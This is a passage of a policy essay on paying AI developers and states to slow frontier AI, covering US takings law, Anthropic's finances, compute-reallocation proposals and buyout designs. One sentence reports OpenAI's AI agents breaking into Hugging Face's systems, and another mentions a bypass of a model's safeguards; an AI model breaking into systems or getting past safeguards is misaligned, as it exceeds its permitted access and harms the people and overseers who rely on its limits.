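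Harstad gives a precedent for paying another country to conserve its resources. In 1987 the environmental group Conservation International and the Frank Weeden Foundation paid $100,000 for Bolivian foreign debt with a face value of $650,000. In return, Bolivia agreed to protect almost 4 million acres of forest and grassland.

Leakage disappears only if the group buys all the deposits that a higher price would bring into use. Harstad acknowledges several ways this could fail. A higher price encourages companies to look for new deposits, and a country might look for coal just to sell it to the group. The group could pay countries not to search, but it would have to know where they might find deposits. Owners might also invest too much in making their mines cheaper to run. The buyers, meanwhile, may delay paying for conservation.

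The prospect of payment can also discourage countries from joining the group that pays. In a simple version of the model with identical countries, three would join if there were no market in deposits. If members have to compensate each outside country for its full loss, only two would join. Compensating only the producers is cheaper and could bring in every country, if demand for fuel responds much less to price than supply does.

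The commitment problem remains even after a sale. A country could nationalise a deposit it had sold and start mining. Harstad suggests that where this is a danger, the group should lease deposits and pay the owners for each period they leave the fuel in the ground. A country that broke the agreement would lose its future income, but the group would have to keep paying for as long as the fuel was worth extracting.

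## What frontier AI developers would lose, and what the law might owe them

When a government buys out a coal plant or a trawler, the owner can show what the asset has earned so far. Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and much of what they would lose under a restriction is profit from models they have not yet trained. These losses could be far larger than anything governments have paid over ozone, coal or fish, but American law would probably not require compensation for most of them.

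### What each kind of restriction would cost

A developer that delays training keeps selling its existing models but starts on the next one later. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this voluntarily in November 2026. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had put off training by at least six weeks to improve the next model's security and alignment (roughly, how well it does what people intend), and was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. A delay like this reduces current revenue only slightly, but it postpones the next model's sales and may leave some machines idle. If rivals keep training, the developer also loses part of its lead.

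A cap on research compute would limit how many of its specialised chips and data centres a developer could use for experiments and training. The developer could still use the rest to run existing models for customers. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue and $5.6 billion in computing costs in the second quarter of 2026. Machines moved from research to serving customers might earn less relative to their cost if demand ran short.

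The greater loss would be slower progress. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's October prospectus as saying that its core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A cap on Anthropic alone would therefore damage it enormously. Capping every developer would remove much of that danger, though it would still hurt whoever had the most compute.

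A block on release stops a developer from selling a model it has already paid to train. The developer loses revenue at once, and customers who had planned to use the model may switch permanently to a rival.

A permanent ceiling on capability would prevent developers from ever profiting from better models. It would also reduce profits from existing ones, because competitors would eventually reach the same ceiling and compete on price. Customers would pay less but would never get the better models. Chips might lose much of their resale value, since every developer would need fewer of them for training.

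Shareholders would not bear all of these losses. Tully counts seven contracts, worth $630 billion, under which Anthropic rents computing capacity or equipment from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic must pay 70% of that, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity, so if a restriction made the capacity useless, its suppliers could lose up to the other $189 billion. Anthropic has also started buying chips for some data centres that other companies operate, which shifts more of the risk to its shareholders.

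### The sums involved

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, offering 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026). The price closed at $97 on the first day, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026). Arab News (2026) had reported a higher valuation, $1.5 trillion, at the lower price of $83. The two reports probably counted the shares differently.

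OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was reportedly worth $1.25 trillion that month (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, according to EconoTimes (*OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

The table compares these figures with the payments that governments have made or planned for other restrictions.

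| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Germany's nuclear settlement | €2.43 billion |
| Germany's lignite contract | €4.35 billion |
| Pledges to the ozone fund, 1991–2025 | $5.14 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion |
| Planned coal compensation in 21 countries | $209 billion |
| Anthropic's computing contracts that it cannot cancel | $441 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation, November 2026 | $1.25 trillion |
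| Anthropic's valuation, November 2026 | $1.3 trillion |

Anthropic's average monthly revenue is now more than rich countries pledged to the ozone fund in 35 years. The contracts it cannot cancel are worth more than twice the planned coal compensation, even though that compensation includes aid for whole regions.

Current profits are much smaller. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter at 11%, which implies a profit of about $1.8 billion before various deductions. At that rate the company would need about 175 years to earn its $1.3 trillion valuation. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Investors in both companies are paying mainly for profits they hope will come later.

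### Why share value overstates the loss

Suppose a developer is worth $1,000 billion. Of this, $150 billion is cash, $350 billion is the value of expected profits from existing models, and $500 billion is the value of expected profits from models it has yet to train. At a discount rate of 10%, a one-year delay in profits from the future models would reduce their value to about $455 billion. The table uses the same method for restrictions that cover every developer. It leaves out the cost of idle machines and any change in profits from existing models.

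| Restriction | When profits from future models arrive | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Block on release for three months | Three months late | $12 billion |
| Delay in training for six months | Six months late | $23 billion |
| Cap on research compute | Two years late | $87 billion |
| Permanent ceiling | Never | $500 billion |

The six-month delay costs the company about 2%, and even the permanent ceiling costs only half, of its value. A limit on training also would not reduce the cash Anthropic actually holds. Tully reported $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale, which raised about $79 billion more before fees, for a total of roughly $200 billion.

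Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to restrictions. In October, Tully reported an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion for Anthropic. Three weeks later the company went public at no more than $1.5 trillion, at least $300 billion less than expected, although no limit on training had been imposed.

On the morning Anthropic announced its own delay, its shares rose about 7%, or roughly $90 billion at the first-day valuation. The delay may not have caused the rise, because rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated that weekend. But a compensation formula based on that day's share price would have produced no loss to compensate.

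Investors may already have paid less for their shares because of the risk of regulation. If future models would be worth $625 billion without a ceiling, and investors see a 20% chance of a ceiling that makes them worthless, they will pay only $500 billion. If a government later imposed the ceiling and paid investors the full $625 billion, it would be compensating them for a risk that had already lowered the price they paid.

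The baseline for measuring a developer's loss is also a problem. A government would impose a ceiling because it thought more capable models were dangerous. If it was right, some of those models would have caused accidents, and the developer would have faced lawsuits or a later ban. Its forgone profit is what it would have earned after those setbacks, which is less than it would have earned if everything had gone well.

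### How American courts decide whether to pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Since 1922, the Supreme Court has accepted that a regulation can be severe enough to count as a taking, even if the owner keeps the property.

A developer would first have to show that it had lost property. Chips, buildings and trade secrets qualify, but patents may not, according to *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026). Trade secrets matter here because secrecy is often the only legal protection for a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Future profit is a much weaker basis for a claim. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court refused compensation to traders who could no longer sell eagle feathers but could still own and exhibit them.

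If a regulation destroys all of a property's economic value, the government generally has to pay the owner. The Supreme Court set out this rule in *Lucas* (1992), a case about a man who could not build on his two beachfront plots, and suggested that an owner who lost 95% of a plot's value might not qualify. Judges disagree about whether the rule applies to anything other than land. A temporary ban is unlikely to count as a total loss. In 2002 the Court rejected a claim of total loss from landowners near Lake Tahoe who could not build for 32 months, because their land would regain its value when the ban ended.

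When a regulation leaves property with some value, courts apply a three-part test from *Penn Central* (1978), a case about New York City's refusal to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. They consider how much value the owner lost, whether the regulation upset reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. Musser calls the meaning of the third part "often mysterious", but owners have a better case when the government takes over property than when it only restricts how the property is used. Courts have no formula for weighing the three parts, and the city owed no compensation in *Penn Central* itself.

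### A limit on training

Musser writes about laws that force companies to disclose secrets. A law restricting AI training would face the same legal tests as those laws, but no court has yet ruled on such a restriction.

Suppose a developer owns chips worth $50 billion and uses $20 billion worth of them for training. If a limit halves the value of the training chips, the developer loses $10 billion. The developer could not easily treat the training chips as separate property from the rest, because courts look at the property as a whole. The loss would then be 20% of the value of all its chips, and a delay of a few months would reduce their value even less.

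Developers would also struggle to argue that a limit was unexpected, because government lawyers would cite requests from the developers' own leaders and employees. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing, or deliberately slowing, AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei has since asked lawmakers to limit the use of AI to build more capable AI.

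A nuclear case from the 1970s is a close parallel. The Nixon administration encouraged a company called Allied-General to build a nuclear plant, and private investors spent over $200 million on it. Later administrations stopped the project because they feared it would help spread nuclear weapons. A federal appeals court refused compensation, reasoning that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public. Germany's nuclear companies did better because the law had promised that they could generate fixed quantities of electricity.

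The character of the restriction would also favour the government, since it would limit a dangerous use of the chips rather than take them for the government's own use. A developer would have a stronger case if the government also permanently banned its existing models and left its equipment with no other use. Even then, just compensation normally means the market value of the property taken, which can be much less than the profit its owner hoped to make.

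### Trade secrets and inspections

Developers have a better claim when the government reveals their secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker had given test data to the Environmental Protection Agency, which wanted to use the data to approve competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that the government owed compensation for data submitted while the law had promised secrecy. It also approved a system that sent disputes over value to arbitration first.

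Massachusetts had no system for compensating tobacco companies when it tried to make them disclose their ingredients. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down the whole law. One judge in the majority thought that publishing a secret destroyed its entire value, while another relied on the *Penn Central* test. Musser therefore advises giving companies a way to claim compensation, so that a dispute over money does not invalidate the law.

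In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI brought the first takings case over AI disclosure, suing to stop a California law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that the law threatened any particular trade secret. xAI has appealed, and the case is still in progress.

A limit on training need not make a developer's secrets public, but inspectors might have to see some of them to check that the developer was complying. Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies and giving them access similar to an employee's. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by making them admit union organisers to their land. The Court distinguished health and safety inspections, so the government could argue that AI inspections are not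 takings either, but no court has decided how far that argument would extend to model weights.

A licensing law could also settle in advance what a developer owns. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) argues that the government must clearly define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. A law might, for instance, give no one a right to release a model until it has passed certain tests. Mark adds that free-speech and administrative law could also limit licensing.

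### Emergencies and national security

The government sometimes owes nothing even when it destroys property completely. During the Second World War, American forces burned privately owned oil stocks in the Philippines to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The Supreme Court refused compensation because the danger was immediate. It also refused to compensate the owners of gold mines the government had closed to free resources for mining more useful metals. But when the government took possession of coal mines to prevent a strike, it had to pay.

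By analogy, the government would be less likely to owe compensation for ordering developers to stop training than for seizing their data centres. Musser suggests that emergency powers and the states' authority to protect public health might justify some AI rules without payment. No court has decided whether a danger from future AI models would be immediate enough to count as an emergency.

The closest recent case about a large technology business is TikTok's. A 2024 law, passed on national security grounds, required its Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or see it banned. TikTok argued that this was a taking. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in December 2024 because ByteDance could still sell the business, so the law had not destroyed all the value of its property. The Supreme Court rejected a free-speech challenge to the law the next month and did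 not rule on takings.

Foreign companies have particular reason to expect restrictions based on national security, since governments have banned imports and trade with hostile countries for centuries. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning to reject a claim by engineers who had lost contracts in Libya because of American sanctions. Since June 2026, it has been harder for an American developer to argue that this reasoning does not apply to models built and sold at home.

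### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government acted under export controls, which restrict the technology that can go to foreigners. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for all customers, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the order by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

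Fortune (2026) reported that the order arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it. By 1 July the government had lifted the controls. In a statement published by MLex (2026), Anthropic said that the bypass method had come from researchers at Amazon. Fable 5 was to return gradually, and US organisations could use Mythos 5 again.

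Anthropic's total revenue averaged about $127 million a day in that quarter. Even a complete shutdown for those 19 days would have cost the company about $2.4 billion in sales, and the order covered only two models. Customers who moved to competitors may have cost it more in the long run. OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 that summer and restrict who could use it.

News coverage of the suspension focused on the security dispute and the return of access, and contained no mention of a payment to Anthropic or a claim for one. Anthropic could have made a claim privately, but it would have had a weak case in court, because the order lasted only a short time and rested on national security, and both models kept most of their value.

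The suspension probably makes future claims even weaker, because investors now know that the government can suspend a developer's best product overnight. The cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) at the time, "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk". FutureSearch, a forecasting company, lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by late May 2027 from 88% to 78%. Anthropic still went public in November, at a valuation above the $965 billion from its last funding round before the order.

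### A bill to take half the shares

Six days after the suspension began, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would make AI companies pay the public. The official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a one-time 50% tax that companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would pay in their own shares. A public fund would hold the shares, worth an estimated $7 trillion, and distribute 5% of their value each year, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American.

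Besides frontier developers, the bill covers data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics, so the government would own half of the AI businesses of companies such as Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft. Those companies would have 90 days to separate their AI operations from the rest. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* casts doubt on whether anyone could draw that line clearly, and raises the question of where the annual payments would come from, since the fund could not sell its shares.

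The legal scholar Ilya Somin had already attacked the plan in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy. He argues that shares are private property and that seizing half of them is a taking, just as seizing half of someone's house would be. The Supreme Court once found a taking when New York made a building's owner give up a small part of the roof for cable television equipment. Somin thinks calling the seizure a tax changes nothing, because otherwise the government could seize any house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land.

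Law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who proposed the idea behind the bill, reply that a tax need not be in cash. Their *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* cites a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. They also consider the AI tax fair, because developers trained their models on the public's work, often without permission.

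The oyster case shows that a government can collect a tax in goods, but oyster shells, unlike shares, carry no voting rights. According to the bill's summary, the fund would use its shares to block company decisions that harm Americans, which supports Somin's view that the bill takes control of property as well as revenue. A cash tax of the same size might be easier to defend in court, but Anthropic could not pay it, because half of $1.3 trillion is $650 billion, more than three times the company's cash. No court has settled the argument, because the bill is only a proposal.

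President Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have favoured a voluntary arrangement for public ownership. Bearer-Friend and Polcz warn that developers could use such a deal to bribe the government to hold back regulation. The shares would then be a side payment to the regulator for not restricting the industry.

Public ownership could also make restriction more expensive for the government. If a ceiling on capability cut the value of AI companies by $500 billion, a fund that owned half of their shares would lose $250 billion, and its annual payments to the public would shrink. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that regulators might hesitate to enforce rules that reduce the value of companies the government partly owns.

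## Ways of paying AI developers to slow down

American law would probably require little compensation for a limit on training, so a payment would mainly buy developers' cooperation. The cheapest designs involve no cash and let developers keep earning money from their existing models. Policy researchers have proposed detailed versions of these. The cash designs mostly extend what governments have done with chemical plants, coal plants and fishing boats. All of these designs are still sketches. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would involve, which lets opponents attack things its supporters don't want and supporters claim benefits it wouldn't bring.

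### Moving compute from research to customers

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes limits that would slow research without cutting off developers' income. Under its main option, each frontier developer would have to spend at least 70% of its compute serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The developer's compensation would be the money it can earn from customers with chips it would otherwise have used for research. The option includes no cash payments, and taxes and subsidies appear only in a list of other possible mechanisms.

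A developer could evade the rule on customers by selling compute to a friendly company, having that company generate training data with it, and then taking the data. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data. Auditors with about as much access as employees would check how developers used their chips.

The publication requirement is meant to discourage developers from passing off capability research as safety research. A regulator would struggle to tell the two apart, because most safety research also teaches a company something about building better models. A developer that has to publish its results pays for any capability research it slips in, while its competitors share the benefit. But it might also keep its best code out of those experiments, which would make the safety work less useful. The group suggests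 starting with a minimum of about 5% and raising it to 25% once the rules work.

A revised proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), followed in November. It would have companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and publish the totals after an independent audit. The government or the companies could then cap the share of compute that goes to capability research. In the paper's example, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year.

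The company in the illustration would have to sell almost three times as much customer service as before, which may be hard to do at a good price. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) reports that by late November SpaceX had cut the rent on its Nvidia Blackwell chips by almost 30% and that Anthropic was returning chips.

A cap set as a percentage also rewards developers for buying more chips. With a 5% limit, a developer that wants 100,000 chips for research needs 2 million in total. A fixed number of research chips would remove this incentive, but someone would have to decide how many each company gets. The AI Futures Project would instead measure how capable models are becoming and adjust the percentages if progress is too fast.

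### What the Institute for Progress would offer

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has proposed a conditional version of pacing. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. One possible threshold is an AI system finding a practical way to break widely used encryption. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers, developing new applications, making models safer, or strengthening society's defences against misuse.

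The report is vague about what those incentives would be. The only subsidy it names for developers' own safety work is a contract with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. CAISI could subsidise compute for alignment teams, or pay companies to adopt better monitoring and ways of verifying how they use their chips. IFP also wants CAISI to draw up guidelines for moving resources while preserving companies' "commercial viability". The report gives no figure for the cost, and it proposes no tax, tax credit or cash payment for slowing down.

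IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for all of CAISI. Anthropic's computing cost about $62 million a day in the second quarter of 2026, so that budget would cover less than a day and a half. Contracts on that scale could pay for particular safety projects, but they could not compensate a developer for moving a large part of its compute.

### A worked example

If a government wanted to compensate a developer for such a move, it could pay the value of the lost research minus the developer's income from the compute freed for customers.

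All the figures in this example are invented. A developer uses 700,000 of its 1 million chips for capability research, 200,000 to serve customers and 100,000 for safety work. For one year, the government imposes the shares that the AI Futures Project proposed in August. Research keeps 50,000 chips, while 500,000 move to serving customers and 150,000 to safety work, bringing those totals to 700,000 and 250,000.

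After running costs, a year of research on one chip adds an average of $40,000 to the developer's future profits, and a chip that serves customers earns $30,000 a year. The price of the chips doesn't matter, because the developer has them either way. The developer loses research worth 650,000 × $40,000, or $26 billion, and earns 500,000 × $30,000, or $15 billion, from the freed chips. The payment covers the difference, which is $11 billion.

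| Situation | Lost research value ($ billion) | Income from freed chips ($ billion) | Payment ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this developer slows down | 26 | 15 | 11 |
| All developers slow down, and research is worth half as much to each | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| The same, but customers' payments per chip fall by 30% | 13 | 10.5 | 2.5 |

Research is worth less to a developer when its rivals also slow down, because much of the value of a better model comes from winning their customers or keeping its own. If their slowing down halves the value of research, the developer gains $2 billion from the change and needs no payment. But it would not make the change alone, because that would cost it $11 billion.

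When every developer switches chips to serving customers at the same time, prices are likely to fall. A 30% fall would bring the payment back up to $2.5 billion. The formula ignores the $1.8 billion the developer would also lose on the 200,000 chips already serving customers.

The safety requirement accounts for $4.5 billion of the $11 billion payment to a developer that slows down alone. The 150,000 extra safety chips would earn that much if they served customers instead, which would reduce the payment to $6.5 billion.

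The government would have trouble working out how much to pay, because only the developer has a good idea of what its research is worth, and it would gain by exaggerating. Income from customers is easier to check, but deducting a developer's actual income would give it no reason to find customers, because each extra dollar it earned would reduce the payment by a dollar. It would be better to deduct what the freed chips could earn at market rents, whether or not the developer rents them out.

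### Paying for safety work

A government could also reimburse developers for the extra cost of making models safer. This would extend to AI the ozone fund's rule of paying for incremental costs but not for improvements. A developer would get the cost of a safety measure, minus the value of any capability the measure added to its models.

That deduction is much harder to calculate for AI research than for a refrigerator factory. The AI Futures Project suggests something similar as an alternative to publication, with auditors estimating how much a company would gain by using what its safety teams learn about capabilities. The baseline is also a problem because developers already do some safety research. If they can relabel it as extra work, the government will pay for research they would have done anyway.

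Reimbursing developers for safety work doesn't necessarily slow them down. A developer could use the money to rent more chips for that work and continue its other research at full speed. To buy a delay, the government would have to combine the payment with a limit on capability research.

The government could also buy computing time and give it to safety researchers. IFP's proposed subsidies for alignment teams would be a small version of this. The AI Futures Project would let developers meet their safety quota by donating compute to outside non-profits, but at their own expense. Buying time on 150,000 chips at the rate in the example would cost $4.5 billion a year. It would also raise demand for chips, encouraging companies to build more data centres, though this matters less while many existing chips lack customers.

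The effect of moving compute to safety research depends on who would otherwise have used the chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking the compute from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from research gives safety researchers more time but delays all the benefits customers would get from better models, while taking it from customers doesn't delay the models. It is better to take the compute from customers if finishing the period of rapid progress would greatly improve their services, and otherwise to take some from research as well.

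In one version of Gan's model, developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51%. When the chance at full speed is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by at most one percentage point more. A government might therefore reduce the risk substantially just by buying compute for safety research at the price customers pay. This depends heavily on the assumption that more compute for safety research produces solutions, which may not hold if the field is short of good ideas or people who can check the results.

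### Paying for idle chips

Governments could pay owners of AI chips through a reverse auction, as Germany did with hard-coal plants and the United States did with West Coast trawlers. Owners would bid the payment they would accept to switch off or scrap their chips, and the government would rank the bids by price per unit of computing power.

The lowest bids might come from owners who had no use for their chips. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, in The Information, describes brokers who think some developers committed to more capacity than they needed. This surplus could become much larger. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) reports an October 2026 estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue.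 An auction held after such a boom could rescue companies that had bought too many chips, and companies that expected a rescue might buy even more.

Spain requires a fishing boat to have spent enough days at sea to qualify for scrapping aid. A similar rule for chips could be a partial remedy. The government could accept only chips that audited records show were used for capability research for most of the previous year. It would also need to limit new chips. Otherwise an owner could sell last year's chips to the government and spend the money on faster ones, much as some New England fishermen used their buyout money to get another boat.

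Switching chips off also costs far more than moving them to other work. A trawler in an overfished sea has few other uses, but a developer can stop training models on a chip and start using it to answer customers' questions the same day. In the worked example, idling the 650,000 research chips would cost $26 billion instead of $11 billion, because the developer would earn nothing from them.

Paying developers to shut chips down costs the government more than paying for other forms of pacing, but it is easier to enforce. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every form of pacing short of a shutdown requires audited reports of what the chips are doing. An inspector can tell much more easily whether a data centre is off than whether it is training a new model or running an old one.

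Chips that have been switched off can be switched back on. The AI Futures Project warns that if an international agreement kept large amounts of compute out of capability research and then collapsed, developers could use that compute to make very rapid progress. Scrapping the chips would prevent this but would destroy equipment that hospitals, scientists and businesses could use.

### A fund that developers finance

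The owners who stayed in the West Coast groundfish fishery repaid most of the cost of buying out those who left. Similarly, AI developers could pay a levy on their research compute into a fund that compensates companies for leaving frontier research.

Suppose five developers each use 100,000 chips for research, and an annual levy of $5,000 per chip is shared among those that stop. If two stop, the other three pay $1.5 billion a year and each of the two receives $750 million. If four stop, the last one pays $500 million and each of the four receives $125 million. If all five stop, the fund has no income. A levy can therefore pay some developers to stop, but it cannot pay all of them unless it also taxes something else, such as revenue from existing models.

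The levy discourages companies from using more chips for research. But the developers who stay might be willing to pay it if they gain the departing companies' customers, and they could use the extra revenue to buy more chips. In the groundfish fishery, a limit on the total catch prevented the remaining boats from taking more fish. A fund for AI would need a similar limit on the total compute used for capability research.

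It would also need permission from Congress, because competitors that privately paid one another to stop developing better products would probably break antitrust law.

### New entrants and research elsewhere

Newcomers could undermine any of these designs. A fund that pays companies to leave frontier research gives investors a reason to start a new company and wait for an offer. An early cut-off date would make newcomers ineligible for payment, but they could still do the research. Researchers could also take what they know to a start-up, even if their former company has left the field and scrapped its chips.

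Customers can do research with the compute that developers free for them. A customer might rent 50,000 chips from a restricted developer and train its own model on them. A limit on frontier companies alone would not cover this, so the government would have to apply the limit to every large user of compute, including those that rent.

Payments to American developers also do not restrain Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. Parrack (2026) is more optimistic in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that the more important American advantage is having about nine times as much compute as China, which becomes more valuable as AI systems do more of the research and other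 work.

If the United States can safely slow down for only about a year, it should avoid commitments that would be hard to reverse. It could pay developers month by month to leave chips idle or use them to handle customers' requests, and stop paying if China came close to catching up. It could not recover chips that it had paid developers to scrap. A longer slowdown would probably require a deal with China.

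### Restraint without payment

Some developers have said that they would accept limits, and a few have slowed down a little without being paid. The July 2026 letter asking the US government to support pacing tools called for an international effort, and 1,134 employees had signed it when it came out. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan, and senior figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which officially endorsed the letter. IFP later counted more than 1,300 signatories. The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown, so companies gave up very little by endorsing it.

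The companies' position makes sense if each would gain from a common limit but lose by acting alone, as the developer does in the worked example. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their situation this way. A law that binds all of them could solve the problem without payment.

According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had to pause training after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns that summer were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

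Anthropic went further in November, when it delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and it received no compensation for either step. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces a passage in which Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

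The delay will probably postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed only the pretraining run, and its other research continued.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated how much waiting periods would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human ability. Its estimates used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent of Lifland's.

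| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
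| 15% cap on research compute | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

A waiting period has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates for waiting periods also assume that developers wait on successive models, so a single company that waits once will achieve much less than estimated. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic's promise to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

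These estimates suggest that a government should be careful about what it pays for. If it had offered $100 million for each week that Anthropic delayed pretraining, it would have spent $600 million to postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. It would also have paid for a delay that Anthropic made without payment. Once developers expect such an offer, they have a reason to wait for payment before making delays they would otherwise have made voluntarily.

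OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a common limit instead. Developers would agree not to train models beyond a certain level, judged partly by perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but think other limits would work better, partly because a company could build a very capable model that scores badly on perplexity.

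### Who gains from a freeze

Leading companies may also favour restrictions because they would benefit from them. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports that critics worry a slowdown among the largest developers could strengthen those companies' hold on the industry just as many others are trying to catch up.

Whether that happens depends on how the rules treat smaller companies. If every company may use 5% of its compute for capability research, one with 1 million chips keeps 50,000 for research, while one with 20,000 keeps only 1,000. The smaller company may also have few customers for its other chips, so an option that preserves an established developer's income could ruin a newcomer. Exempting small companies would help them catch up, but it would also let investors continue the research under another name.

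If a freeze protects the leading developers from competition, the value of that protection should be subtracted from any compensation they receive. Suppose a leading developer loses $11 billion from slower research but keeps $4 billion in profits that new competitors would otherwise have taken. Its net loss is $7 billion, so paying it $11 billion would overcompensate it by $4 billion. The competitors who lost the chance to make those profits would have a better case for compensation, but they are less able to block the restriction.

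## Ways of paying states that hold much of the world's compute

If only the United States slowed its AI developers, China would probably catch up in about a year, so a longer slowdown needs the consent of other governments. States have agreed to restrictions in exchange for compensation before. In 1911 Japan and Britain, which acted for Canada, agreed to stop hunting fur seals at sea in return for a share of the skins that other countries took on land.

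### The fur seal treaty of 1911

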